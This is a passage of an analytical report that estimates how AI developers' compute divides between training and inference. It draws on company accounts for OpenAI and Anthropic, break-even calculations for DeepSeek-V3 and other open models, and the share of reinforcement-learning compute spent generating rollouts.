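By Amazon's 2018 claims, a customer might spend nine dollars on inference for each dollar on training, and Elastic Inference's full 75% saving would cut the nine dollars to $2.25. Inference would then make up 69% of the total, close to Meta's capacity figure. The vendors' original figure may well have been right for many of their customers, who often trained a modest model once and then kept a server running around the clock. But it depended on how well those customers used their hardware, and it did not cover companies' whole research programs.

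These qualifications soon disappeared. *Great Power, Great Responsibility* (2022), a paper on saving energy in language models, cites estimates from Nvidia and Amazon as evidence that inference makes up 80% or more of "AI computational demand", which treats a share of customers' costs as a share of computation. Sastry and colleagues' figure of 90% of AWS's workload probably comes from the same claim. By then, Google and Meta had measured their own fleets, and both had found that inference made up a smaller share.

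### What carries over to language models

Inference is expensive today for mostly the same reasons as before large language models. Its cost still grows with use, and companies still need enough machines for busy hours. Memory speed limited four of the six applications on Google's first TPU, as it limits decode today. Users already expected fast responses, and Jouppi and colleagues found that the resulting time limits left a GPU of the time underused and only slightly faster than a CPU.

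These percentages do not carry over to large language models, because training runs and predictions both take far more compute than they did, and the split between them would have stayed the same only by coincidence. One of the networks that ran on the first TPU had 20 million parameters and needed about 40 million operations per prediction. An 8-billion-parameter language model needs about 8 trillion operations to write a 500-token answer, or 200,000 times as many. Training runs grew by similarly large factors, as the comparison with GPT-3 shows.

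A language model also does not need hourly updates to stay useful, so a developer can serve one version for months, which raises inference's share of compute. But a frontier developer spends far more on preparing the next model than Meta spent on refreshing a recommender.

Data handling probably matters much less for large language models than for recommendation models. Meta's recommendation data had reached exabytes. The 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 would fill about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token, less than a ten-thousandth of an exabyte.

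Google's 2025 paper *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* concerns the delivery of AI to users, so it does not update the 60/40 split. A current figure for Google or Meta would be hard to compare with one for OpenAI, because Google and Meta still run recommendation and ranking systems for billions of people alongside their language models.

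## What company accounts show about OpenAI, Anthropic and others

Outsiders have to use spending to estimate how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute, whereas Google and Meta could measure the use of their own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud providers, so a year's cloud bill is a fair measure of their compute. An analyst sorts the reported spending into serving and research, then takes the ratio.

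Company accounts have no standard line for inference, so it is hard to separate from training. Cost of revenue covers what a company spends to deliver the products it sells. Research and development covers compute for experiments and training, but also researchers' pay. Spending on free ChatGPT users could count as cost of revenue or as marketing, since free use attracts paying customers.

### OpenAI in 2024

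Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with $5 billion for research and $2 billion for inference. The underlying figures came from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. According to press reports, the documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute amortized over "multiple years". Amortizing spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so OpenAI must have spent more than $1 billion on this research compute in 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure to $2 billion. Before rounding, inference made up 26% of the total. A three-year schedule would lower that share to 23%.

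The estimate omits Microsoft's inference with OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks this was probably less than OpenAI's own inference, because Microsoft's versions reportedly earned less revenue. Even if the two had been equal, counting both would raise the inference share to only 42%.

*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published by the technology writer Ed Zitron in June 2026, gives figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. In 2024, cost of revenue was $2.65 billion and research and development was $7.81 billion. Cost of revenue was therefore 25% of the sum, almost the same as Epoch AI's share. The match is partly coincidence, because both figures include costs other than compute, but $5 billion of compute would fit well within the research and development figure.

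Citing another set of documents, Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* had earlier reported that OpenAI spent $3.77 billion on inference in 2024 at Azure, Microsoft's cloud. That is twice Epoch AI's figure and would raise the inference share to 43%. But it also equals OpenAI's audited cost of revenue and sales and marketing expense combined. If all of it had served users, those two lines could not have included any salaries, advertising or payment fees. Either the Azure figure includes inference that OpenAI did for research, or it measures something other than the expense OpenAI recorded.

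### OpenAI in 2025

Epoch AI gets its even split for 2025 by assigning about $8 billion of the reported $16.3 billion in cloud spending to research. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts inference at $8.4 billion, which is 52% of the total Epoch AI used.

The total has some independent support. Epoch AI converted the spending into chips at the rental prices of the time and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million it estimated from the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed. Both estimates have wide margins of error, so actual spending could still be a few billion dollars higher.

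The audited accounts give this picture of the same year. The percentages are calculations by Cape Fear Advisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*.

| Expense in 2025 | Total | Paid to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $7.5 billion | $6.05 billion (81%) |
| Research and development | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion (55%) |
| Sales and marketing | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion (9%) |
| General and administrative | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion (3%) |

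Comparing the first two totals gives an inference share of 28%, which is too low because so much of the research spending is staff pay. The payments to Microsoft give 36%, which is a better estimate because most of what OpenAI buys from Microsoft is presumably compute.

These payments also conflict with the even split. The research charge from Microsoft alone is $10.59 billion, about a third more than Epoch AI's figure for all of OpenAI's research compute. If that charge was entirely for research compute and the total bill was $16.3 billion, only $5.7 billion, or 35%, would remain for serving. The reported inference cost is $8.4 billion, which is $2.7 billion more than that, so at least one of these figures must cover something other than what it appears to.

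Total compute spending may have been higher. Adding $8.4 billion for inference to $10.59 billion for research gives $19 billion, of which inference is 44%. OpenAI's research expenses were large enough to include that much compute. If only $8 billion of them had been compute, the other $11 billion would have gone to staff, data and other costs, which seems high given that stock awards to OpenAI's entire workforce came to about $6 billion that year.

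Or OpenAI may have recorded some inference as research and development. Zitron's Azure documents suggest this. They show $8.67 billion of inference spending in the first nine months of 2025, while the Microsoft charges that OpenAI recorded outside research came to only $6.6 billion for the whole year. If both figures are right, OpenAI had recorded at least $2.1 billion of Azure inference as research by the end of September. If inference spending in the fourth quarter matched the third, the amount for the year would be $5.7 billion.

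Some of this could be internal inference, which counts as research compute. The inference share could then be near 35%. If it was inference for users, the split is still even.

The Azure documents evidently do not cover all transactions between OpenAI and Microsoft, though their inference figures could still be correct. Zitron inferred that OpenAI's revenue was at least $4.3 billion through September, based on the payments listed under its agreement to share 20% of revenue with Microsoft. Audited revenue for the full year was $13.07 billion. Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* argues that the audited accounts refute Zitron's claim that other reporters had greatly inflated OpenAI's sales.

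### Where OpenAI books its free users

Only about 50 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay for it, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) subtract the reported $4.5 billion cost of serving paying users in 2025 from a total inference cost of over $8 billion, and conclude that free users cost around $4 billion. This remainder would also include any internal inference in the total. PitchBook (2026) estimates the cost of free users at $2.9 billion and notes that no public disclosure shows it.

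Sevilla and colleagues infer from two conflicting press reports that OpenAI books inference for free users under sales and marketing. The first report put sales and marketing at $300 million for 2024, but the later one described $2 billion in the first half of 2025 as nearly double the amount for all of 2024. Both could be right if only the later figures include inference for free users. The audited figure for 2024, $1.11 billion, agrees with the later report. The Information reports that some AI startups, including the maker of the coding tool Cursor, classify part of their inference as marketing. This improves gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after cost of revenue, but leaves the overall loss unchanged.

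OpenAI's payments to Microsoft count against this explanation, because only $0.53 billion of its sales and marketing spending went to Microsoft. If that spending included $4 billion of inference for free users, other cloud providers must have supplied nearly seven-eighths of that inference, even though Microsoft received four-fifths of OpenAI's cost of revenue that year.

PitchBook instead includes the cost of serving free users in OpenAI's reported gross margin of 33%, which would make it part of cost of revenue. Adding the $2.9 billion for free users to the $4.5 billion for paying users gives $7.4 billion, close to the $7.5 billion cost of revenue in the accounts. But that leaves almost no room for Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which could be as much as $2.6 billion and which Sevilla and colleagues say would normally be included. The audited accounts also imply a gross margin of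 43%. A 33% margin would require $8.8 billion of costs, so at least $1.3 billion of the costs used to calculate it must be recorded outside cost of revenue.

The gap in the Azure figures would be consistent with OpenAI booking the cost of serving free users under research and development, though no source proposes this. OpenAI may well spread the cost over several expense lines. The table shows what each possibility would mean for 2025.

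| Treatment of free users | Serving | Research | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out entirely | $4.5 billion | $10.6 billion | 30% |
| Booked under cost of revenue | at most $7.5 billion | $10.6 billion | at most 41% |
| Booked under sales and marketing | $8.4 billion | $10.6 billion | 44% |
| Booked under research and development | $8.4 billion | $7.9 billion | 52% |

The first three rows count only Microsoft's research charge as research compute, so any research on other clouds would lower those shares. The last row keeps Epoch AI's total of $16.3 billion and counts as research everything in it that did not go to serving users.

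The mistake in the first row is easy to make because OpenAI tracks a "compute margin" that excludes free users. This margin reached 70% in October 2025, up from 52% at the end of 2024, according to *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says* (Bergen, 2025). Taking the other 30% of revenue as OpenAI's inference cost would give $3.9 billion for the year, less than half the reported amount.

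The size of the change from 2024 to 2025 is uncertain. Epoch AI's estimates put the inference share at about a quarter in 2024 and about half in 2025. In the audited accounts, cost of revenue grew 2.8-fold and research and development 2.5-fold, so the ratio between them rose only from 25% to 28%. Both sources show inference growing faster than research, but some of the apparent doubling may come from differences in what the reports counted.

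### The final run's part of research compute

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. They divided the estimated cost of training the models each company released by the company's reported research compute spending, which Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They shifted the training costs one quarter earlier because companies spend the money before they release the models.

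For most models, the cost calculation starts with training FLOP:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on the Nvidia chips that Denain and Wu assume takes about 1.1 million chip-hours at 25% utilization and costs about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. They ran the calculation 50,000 times, varying utilization, price and any training compute the companies had not disclosed.

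OpenAI's result depends mostly on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI knew more about the cluster that trained this model than about how much computation the training took, so it estimated the cost by multiplying 40,000 to 100,000 H100s by 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of each range gives about $390 million, roughly four-fifths of the $500 million that Epoch AI attributes to all of OpenAI's final runs. The low values together give $130 million and the high values $1.2 billion, so the final runs' share could be well above or below a tenth.

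MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final training run cost an estimated $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low because the research spending still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Z.ai's estimated share is probably too high because its disclosed spending omits the hardware it owns.

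These are also shares of spending, which can differ from shares of computation because chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs and after failed jobs. If OpenAI's other research achieved half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would account for 9.6% of the spending but 17.5% of the FLOP.

Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier spend less on experiments because they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai does not fit, since the share it spends on experiments is close to OpenAI's. Three companies with such wide ranges are too little evidence to tell whether the idea is right, but the data make it unlikely that final runs take most of any of these companies' research compute.

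### Anthropic before its prospectus

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so inference made up 40% of the combined amount. The research figure is a reported cost of training. Epoch AI derived the inference figure from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, assuming that the other 60% of revenue all went to inference. Both figures rest on company projections from December 2025, which Epoch AI expected to be close to the final results.

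Part of that 60% may not have been compute. Anthropic reportedly paid $360 million of its 2025 revenue to the cloud companies that resell its models. If the $2.7 billion includes that sum, the inference share falls to 36%.

Anthropic and OpenAI also account differently for models resold through cloud providers, which distorts comparisons. Anthropic records all the revenue from Claude use through Amazon's cloud and pays for the compute. In 2025, OpenAI recorded 20% of the revenue when customers used its models through Microsoft's cloud, and paid for none of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that resold inference made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. Without it, Anthropic's inference share for 2025 would be about 33%, which is a better figure to compare with OpenAI's.

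The smaller companies spent much less on inference. MiniMax spent $38 million on it in the first three quarters of 2025, 21% of its compute spending, and Z.ai spent $9 million in the first half, 5% of its compute spending. Both companies publish most of their models, so other firms can run them without adding to the developers' inference spending.

### Anthropic's prospectus and the 85% margin

Anthropic's own figures for 2026 are more reliable than press reports but less useful for separating training from inference. The company published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock listing, on October 26. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion. Sacra's *Anthropic*, citing a November 2 amendment, reports a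 compute and infrastructure expense of $9.863 billion for the third quarter alone. Neither account gives a separate figure for answering customers' requests, and Sacra cautions that the expense covers more than that.

The filing supports the earlier estimate of Anthropic's total. Compute and infrastructure cost $4.38 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The fourth quarter would have to have cost about $2.4 billion for the year to reach the reported $6.8 billion. That is between the average of $1.5 billion a quarter for the first three quarters and the $3.4 billion that Sacra's figures imply for the first quarter of 2026.

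A serving margin would be enough to divide the 2026 expense. Palazzolo's newsletter about the filing in The Information, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, seems to give one, but the title does not define it. If the margin is revenue less all serving compute, and if it applies to the first half of 2026, serving cost 15% of revenue, or $2.4 billion, and the inference share would be 27%. If the margin leaves out free users, as OpenAI's compute margin does, 27% is too low. If it covers only one product or model, it can't be used to calculate the company's split.

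The result is very sensitive to the margin. Each point of margin moves the inference share by 1.8 points in the other direction:

| Revenue left after serving compute | Serving compute, first half of 2026 | Inference share |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | $2.4 billion | 27% |
| 73% | $4.4 billion | 49% |
| 60% | $6.5 billion | 73% |
| 45% | $9.0 billion | 100% |

In the last row, the 40% margin reported for 2025 implies that serving would have cost $9.8 billion, more than Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense. The margin has therefore almost certainly risen, but serving's share of that expense could still be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all of it. The 27% figure depends on what the 85% means, and should not be compared with OpenAI's share until that is clear.

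### Labs without separate accounts

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI are parts of larger companies, so they have no cloud bills to sort. For them Epoch AI estimates chips instead. Its medians for December 2025, from the Epoch AI explorer of chip users, cover research and serving together:

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
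| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The width of each interval depends on the kind of evidence. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, and Epoch AI converted it to a number of chips using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. The figure for Anthropic's capacity comes from a rival's memo, and about half of that capacity was probably Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest. At Meta, the main unknown is how many chips the recommender systems use. Epoch AI attributes about half of Meta's operating chips to the lab, an estimate it calls "vibe-sy".

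DeepMind's figure also depends on an estimate of its share of Google's compute. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of that half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total.

Two rough estimates of how DeepMind's chips divide between training and inference give different results. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported nearly $17 billion of central expenses in 2025, mostly for shared AI research. From these expenses, Epoch AI tentatively infers that DeepMind's research used about a million H100-equivalents, which would leave an inference share of 37%. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training took 40% of all Google's compute. Combined with Epoch AI's total, that leaves only 13% for inference, which seems too low for a lab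 whose models answer questions in Google Search. The two estimates probably define DeepMind's boundaries differently, and a modest error in either one would change the inference share severalfold.

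## Lifetime inference compared with training for a single model

Company accounts cannot show how much compute went to training and serving any one model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published enough about its V3 model to compare the two. At the rate of use in early 2025, serving V3 would take about two months to use as many chip-hours as the final training run, and a little over three months to use as many FLOP.

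### The break-even point

By the rules of thumb for FLOP, serving has used as much compute as the final training run when

2 × active parameters × tokens served = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

tokens served = 3 × training tokens

The model's size cancels out because training compute and inference compute are both proportional to it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the same formula for lifetime compute, with general constants in place of 6 and 2. Unlike the rule above, which counts both input and output tokens, it counts only output tokens, so its serving constant has to include the compute used to read prompts.

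Training a small model for longer, which saves inference compute, also delays the break-even point. Under the Chinchilla rule, an 8-billion-parameter model would train on 160 billion tokens and break even after serving 480 billion tokens. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so that model breaks even after serving 45 trillion.

The break-even point can come much sooner when measured in energy. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, measured the electricity used to train the OLMo family of open models, then ran 2,400 chat prompts through several models on a single H100. In some scenarios, a few billion requests would use as much electricity as all of the training. The three-times rule would put the break-even point at about 11 billion requests of the length tested for the smallest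 OLMo models, which were trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, and higher for the larger ones. A likely reason is that a single chip answering chat requests has low utilization but still draws a lot of power.

### DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the model's training at 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 designed to meet US export rules. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of those hours. Extending the model's context length took 119,000, and post-training took only 5,000. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token.

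DeepSeek published statistics for 24 hours of its online service, starting at noon on February 27, 2025. The service ran on an average of 226.75 nodes with eight H800s each. It received 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them already cached, and produced 168 billion output tokens. The FLOP calculation counts 434 billion tokens, leaving out the cached ones because the chips reused stored results for them.

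| | Final training run | One day of serving | Days to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 2,788,000 | 43,536 | 64 |
| FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²² | 102 |

After a year at this rate, serving would have used 5.7 times as many chip-hours as the final training run and 3.6 times as many FLOP.

The comparison is inexact because the serving figures combine V3 with R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on the same base, while the training figures leave out R1's additional training. Every 100,000 chip-hours of that training would delay the break-even point by 2.3 days. The calculation also assumes that every day resembled the one DeepSeek reported. On that day, V3 was about two months old and R1 about five weeks old, so earlier traffic was probably lower and the real break-even point probably came later.

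DeepSeek also moves chips from serving to research at night, when fewer people use its models. Serving occupied 278 nodes at its peak. A company that kept all 278 reserved for serving around the clock would reach break-even in 52 days instead of 64, without answering any more requests.

### Why chip-hours and FLOP give different dates

DeepSeek's chips did about 1.6 times as many FLOP per hour in training as in serving. By the simple rules, utilization was 33% of the H800's 16-bit peak in training and 21% in serving. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports 39% for training. Most of the difference comes from the paper's count of 250 billion FLOP per training token, which includes attention, compared with 222 billion by the simple rule.

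DeepSeek reported that a node processed about 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill, including cached tokens, or produced about 14,800 output tokens per second in decode. At those speeds, the day's traffic needed 95 nodes for prefill and 131 for decode, a total that agrees with the reported average. Utilization works out at 30% in prefill, nearly as high as in training, but only 14% in decode.

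Memory speed explains most of this difference. For every new token, the chips have to read the stored results for the whole conversation so far, which Zhao and colleagues put at 70 kilobytes per token of context. The average context was 4,989 tokens, so each output token required reading about 350 megabytes. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would need about 2.6 gigabytes for the same context. DeepSeek also spreads the model over 144 chips during decode so that each expert can process a larger batch. With a less efficient design, serving would need more chips and reach break-even sooner in chip-hours, though not in FLOP.

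Caching delays the point at which the compute used for serving matches the compute used for training, whether measured in chip-hours or FLOP. Without it, DeepSeek would have needed roughly 123 more nodes for prefill, and serving would have matched training after 42 days in chip-hours and 57 days in FLOP. Caching also widens the gap between the two dates, because it removes prefill work, which uses the chips efficiently, and leaves decode, which uses them less efficiently.

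The 102-day figure omits attention compute, which matters more in serving because conversations are longer than most training texts. If attention compute grows in proportion to context length, and every token served had the average context of 4,989 tokens, including attention in both training and serving would shorten the figure to about 88 days.

### Newer open-weight models

Newer models have to process more tokens before their inference compute matches their training compute, because they train on more data. The table applies the three-times rule to five models. Its last column assumes that each model processed 434 billion uncached tokens a day, as DeepSeek's service did in February 2025.

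| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Break-even tokens | Days at DeepSeek's 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 44 trillion | 102 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 45 trillion | 104 |
| Beam | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 71 trillion | 165 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 96 trillion | 221 |
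| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 99 trillion | 228 |

The figures for the last two models come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Training V4-Pro took nearly four times as much compute as training V4-Flash, but their break-even points are almost the same. These dates don't measure how much people use the models, and DeepSeek's traffic may have grown enough since early 2025 to cancel out the effect of the extra training data.

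The rule is more reliable for training than for serving. Attention took about 2% of Beam's pretraining compute, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, but it can dominate when a model works with a very long context. A model that mostly runs agents would therefore reach break-even sooner. New designs reduce the compute needed for long contexts. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs 27% as many FLOP per token as the earlier V3.2, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters.

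### OpenAI's models

OpenAI does not publish the size or training data of its main models, so calculations for them rely on rougher evidence. For the period when GPT-4 was its leading model, Epoch AI's figures of 100 billion tokens a day and 10 trillion training tokens imply that inference would have matched training compute after 300 days. The daily figure covered all of OpenAI's models, some smaller than GPT-4, so GPT-4 alone would have taken longer. But the daily figure also seems to exclude input tokens. If OpenAI's models processed 1.6 uncached input tokens for every output token, as DeepSeek's did, the 300 days would fall to 116.

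For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, the comparison has to be in dollars. Epoch AI estimates that its final training run took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $22 million to $112 million at 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. OpenAI's reported inference spending of $1.8 billion in 2024 averages $4.9 million a day. If GPT-4o accounted for half of that spending, the cost of serving it would match the cost of the final run in 9 to 46 days. If it accounted for a quarter, this would take 18 to 91 days. Microsoft's own use of the model would shorten these times.

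Inference spending on GPT-5 probably also matched the cost of its final training run quickly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, partly because competition left it little time for a larger one. The estimated cost of GPT-4.5's final run, about $390 million, can therefore serve as a rough ceiling for GPT-5's. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference for all its models during GPT-5's four months as the flagship, or about $31 million a day. If half of that was for GPT-5, inference spending on it would have reached $390 million in 25 days and $1.2 billion, the high estimate for GPT-4.5's run, in 76 days.

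Token counts give a similar result. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* reports that developers' use of OpenAI's models had reached 6 billion tokens a minute by October 2025, or 8.6 trillion a day. If GPT-5 had trained on 100 trillion tokens, about three times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and handled all of this traffic, its inference compute would equal its training compute after 35 days, or after 62 if the cache supplied the same fraction of tokens as at DeepSeek. Including ChatGPT's users would shorten these times, but excluding the developer traffic that other models handled would lengthen them.

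### What changes the ratio

A model can lose most of its users before its inference compute matches its training compute. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for 127 days. If DeepSeek had retired V3 after 127 days of use at the reported rate, inference would have used twice as many chip-hours as the final training run but only 1.24 times as many FLOP. With a third of the traffic, inference would have used less than the final training run by both measures. Older models often stay available to developers after they are replaced, though, so their use can continue.

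Some models are never deployed to users. To make V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then trained a single model to learn from their outputs, a process called distillation. Each specialist has a ratio of zero by itself, because only the combined model serves users.

Distillation also makes it unclear which training to count. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning with the help of a model from the R1 series, but does not list that teacher's training in the 2.788 million chip-hours. Epoch AI raises the same problem for larger models that generate synthetic data for smaller ones. If a student model takes a tenth as much compute to train as its teacher, counting the teacher's whole run as part of the student's training would mean the student needs eleven times as much inference to match its training compute. Dividing the teacher's compute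 among several students would make the increase smaller.

When a model's weights are open, its developer's serving can be a small part of the model's total use. Anyone with enough hardware can run V3, and DeepSeek's figures cover only its own website, app and paid service for developers. If other companies together served as many tokens as DeepSeek did, V3's total inference FLOP would match its training FLOP in 51 days instead of 102. Aubakirova and Midha (2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 60 model providers and handled over a trillion tokens a day in late 2025. Nobody has a full count, though, and OpenRouter's data exclude requests sent directly to providers and those from companies that run open models on their own machines.

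### Adding experiments to the training side

The break-even dates so far count only final training runs. DeepSeek's technical report excludes earlier research and small-scale tests of the model's design, and DeepSeek has not disclosed how much compute they took. Figures from other developers show roughly how much including such work could change the dates.

Morrison and colleagues counted 813 development runs for the OLMo models, which used 680,000 chip-hours and had about half the environmental impact of the final runs. The shares that Denain and Wu estimate for final runs at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI imply much more research for each final run. Applying each developer's ratio to DeepSeek-V3 gives these dates:

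| Research counted along with the final run | Total relative to final run | Days to break even, in chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 64 |
| At OLMo's ratio | 1.5 | 96 |
| At MiniMax's ratio | 4.4 | 283 |
| At Z.ai's ratio | 8.1 | 521 |
| At OpenAI's ratio | 10.4 | 667 |

At OpenAI's ratio, V3 would have to stay in service for almost two years at constant use to break even. If use doubled every six months, it would break even after about 11 months. Including experiments can also reverse which unit gives the earlier break-even. If experiments achieved half the utilization of the final run, V3 would break even at OpenAI's ratio after about 585 days measured in FLOP, sooner than in chip-hours.

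For GPT-5, Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before release, more than the $4 billion it spent on inference afterward. But the $5 billion includes salaries. If compute was about 60% of that total, as in Epoch AI's estimates for the whole year, research compute cost $3 billion, and inference spending across all of OpenAI's models would have matched it in about 95 days.

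Which experiments count toward GPT-5's development is partly a matter of choice. Sevilla and colleagues start counting after OpenAI released o3, an earlier reasoning model, in April 2025. Their count leaves out earlier research on o1 and o3 that also contributed to GPT-5, and it includes some spending on experiments that failed or that will help GPT-5's successors.

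## Inference performed inside training and research

Part of the research compute that delays these break-even dates is internal inference. This includes generating rollouts and synthetic data, testing unfinished models, and running agents that do some of the researchers' work.

### One reinforcement-learning step

In pretraining the text already exists, but in reinforcement learning the model has to write what it learns from. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, describe how this works for an open-weight model from the company Prime Intellect, which has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Each step has four parts:

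1. The model writes 16 rollouts for each of 256 problems. That makes 4,096 rollouts, each up to 65,536 tokens long.
2. A grader scores them. In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the correct one, and a 7-billion-parameter model rechecks answers that the program marked wrong. For code, the grader runs up to 15 tests on each solution.
3. The training chips update the model's parameters, or weights. A rollout that scored above the average for its problem becomes more likely, and one that scored below it becomes less likely.
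4. The training chips send the new weights to the servers that generate rollouts. Each server needs its own copy, about 212 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

Prime Intellect got the best throughput from its 60 servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 chips, by using 44 for inference and 16 for training. So 73% of the chips in this training run were doing inference.

Generation's share is much lower when measured in FLOP. By the rules of thumb, generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it, so generation accounts for 25% of the FLOP if the model trains on every rollout. Together, the two shares imply that a training chip does about eight times as much arithmetic per hour as a generating chip. Discarded rollouts narrow the gap because they use generation compute without adding training.

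Generation's share is even larger when measured by time than in Prime Intellect's chip count. In the runs that *History Rhymes* (2025) analyzes, generation took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers could be up to 16,000 tokens long. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%. Grading usually takes less time. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that grading takes under 15% of training time for reasoning tasks, even including inference by a reference model, a fixed copy used for comparison.

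Reinforcement learning needs so much generation partly because each rollout teaches the model very little. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* contrasts this with pretraining, where the model learns from every token of text. A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit of information, even if the graded rollout is 65,536 tokens long.

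### Long rollouts and idle chips

Rollouts vary enormously in length, and a model must generate each one's tokens in order. At 50 tokens per second, a 6,000-token answer takes two minutes and a 65,536-token answer takes 22. If the update has to wait for the whole batch, many chips will be largely idle for most of that time. In one step that *History Rhymes* examined, the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

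Buying more chips barely helps. *DORA* (2026) explains that memory speed limits decode, so extra computing power doesn't shorten the longest rollouts. Chips that are still working also become less efficient as their batches shrink. Dropping the long rollouts would solve the problem, but they are often the most useful for training.

Asynchronous designs let generation continue during training. Prime Intellect's system starts a new request as soon as a group of rollouts finishes. When new weights arrive, the servers pause briefly, load them, and continue the unfinished rollouts with the updated model. Without these mid-rollout updates, each step took more than twice the usual 1,500 seconds. If training time stayed the same, generation would then take at least 85% of the busy chip time instead of 73%, which is close to the figures in *History Rhymes*.

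The drawback is that the model learns partly from rollouts generated by older versions of itself. Prime Intellect discards any rollout generated by more than eight versions. ROLL Flash, a system described in *Part II* (2025), also limits how outdated the generating model may be. *RollPacker* avoids the problem by keeping training synchronous. It groups the prompts that need long answers into a few rounds so that the other rounds finish quickly.

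DeepSeek now uses asynchronous generation for nearly all its reinforcement learning, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Its chips alternate between generating samples and training, and training interrupts generation once enough samples are ready. Separating inference from training in such a system requires a record of how the chips spent their time, not just a chip count. The earlier model *INTELLECT-2* (2025) instead spread the work over many locations. Most of its compute was in machines that only generated rollouts, and these could use consumer-grade chips.

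This is why Denain and Wu assume lower utilization for reinforcement learning (5–20%) than for pretraining (15–35%). Prime Intellect's figures support such a gap. If its training chips achieved 25% utilization and its generating chips an eighth of that, the average would be about 9%. Lower utilization makes each FLOP more expensive. If a developer used the same number of FLOP for pretraining and reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning would take two-thirds of the chip-hours at the midpoints of Denain and Wu's ranges, or 82% with the 1–10% range for reinforcement learning in their appendix.

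### Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining

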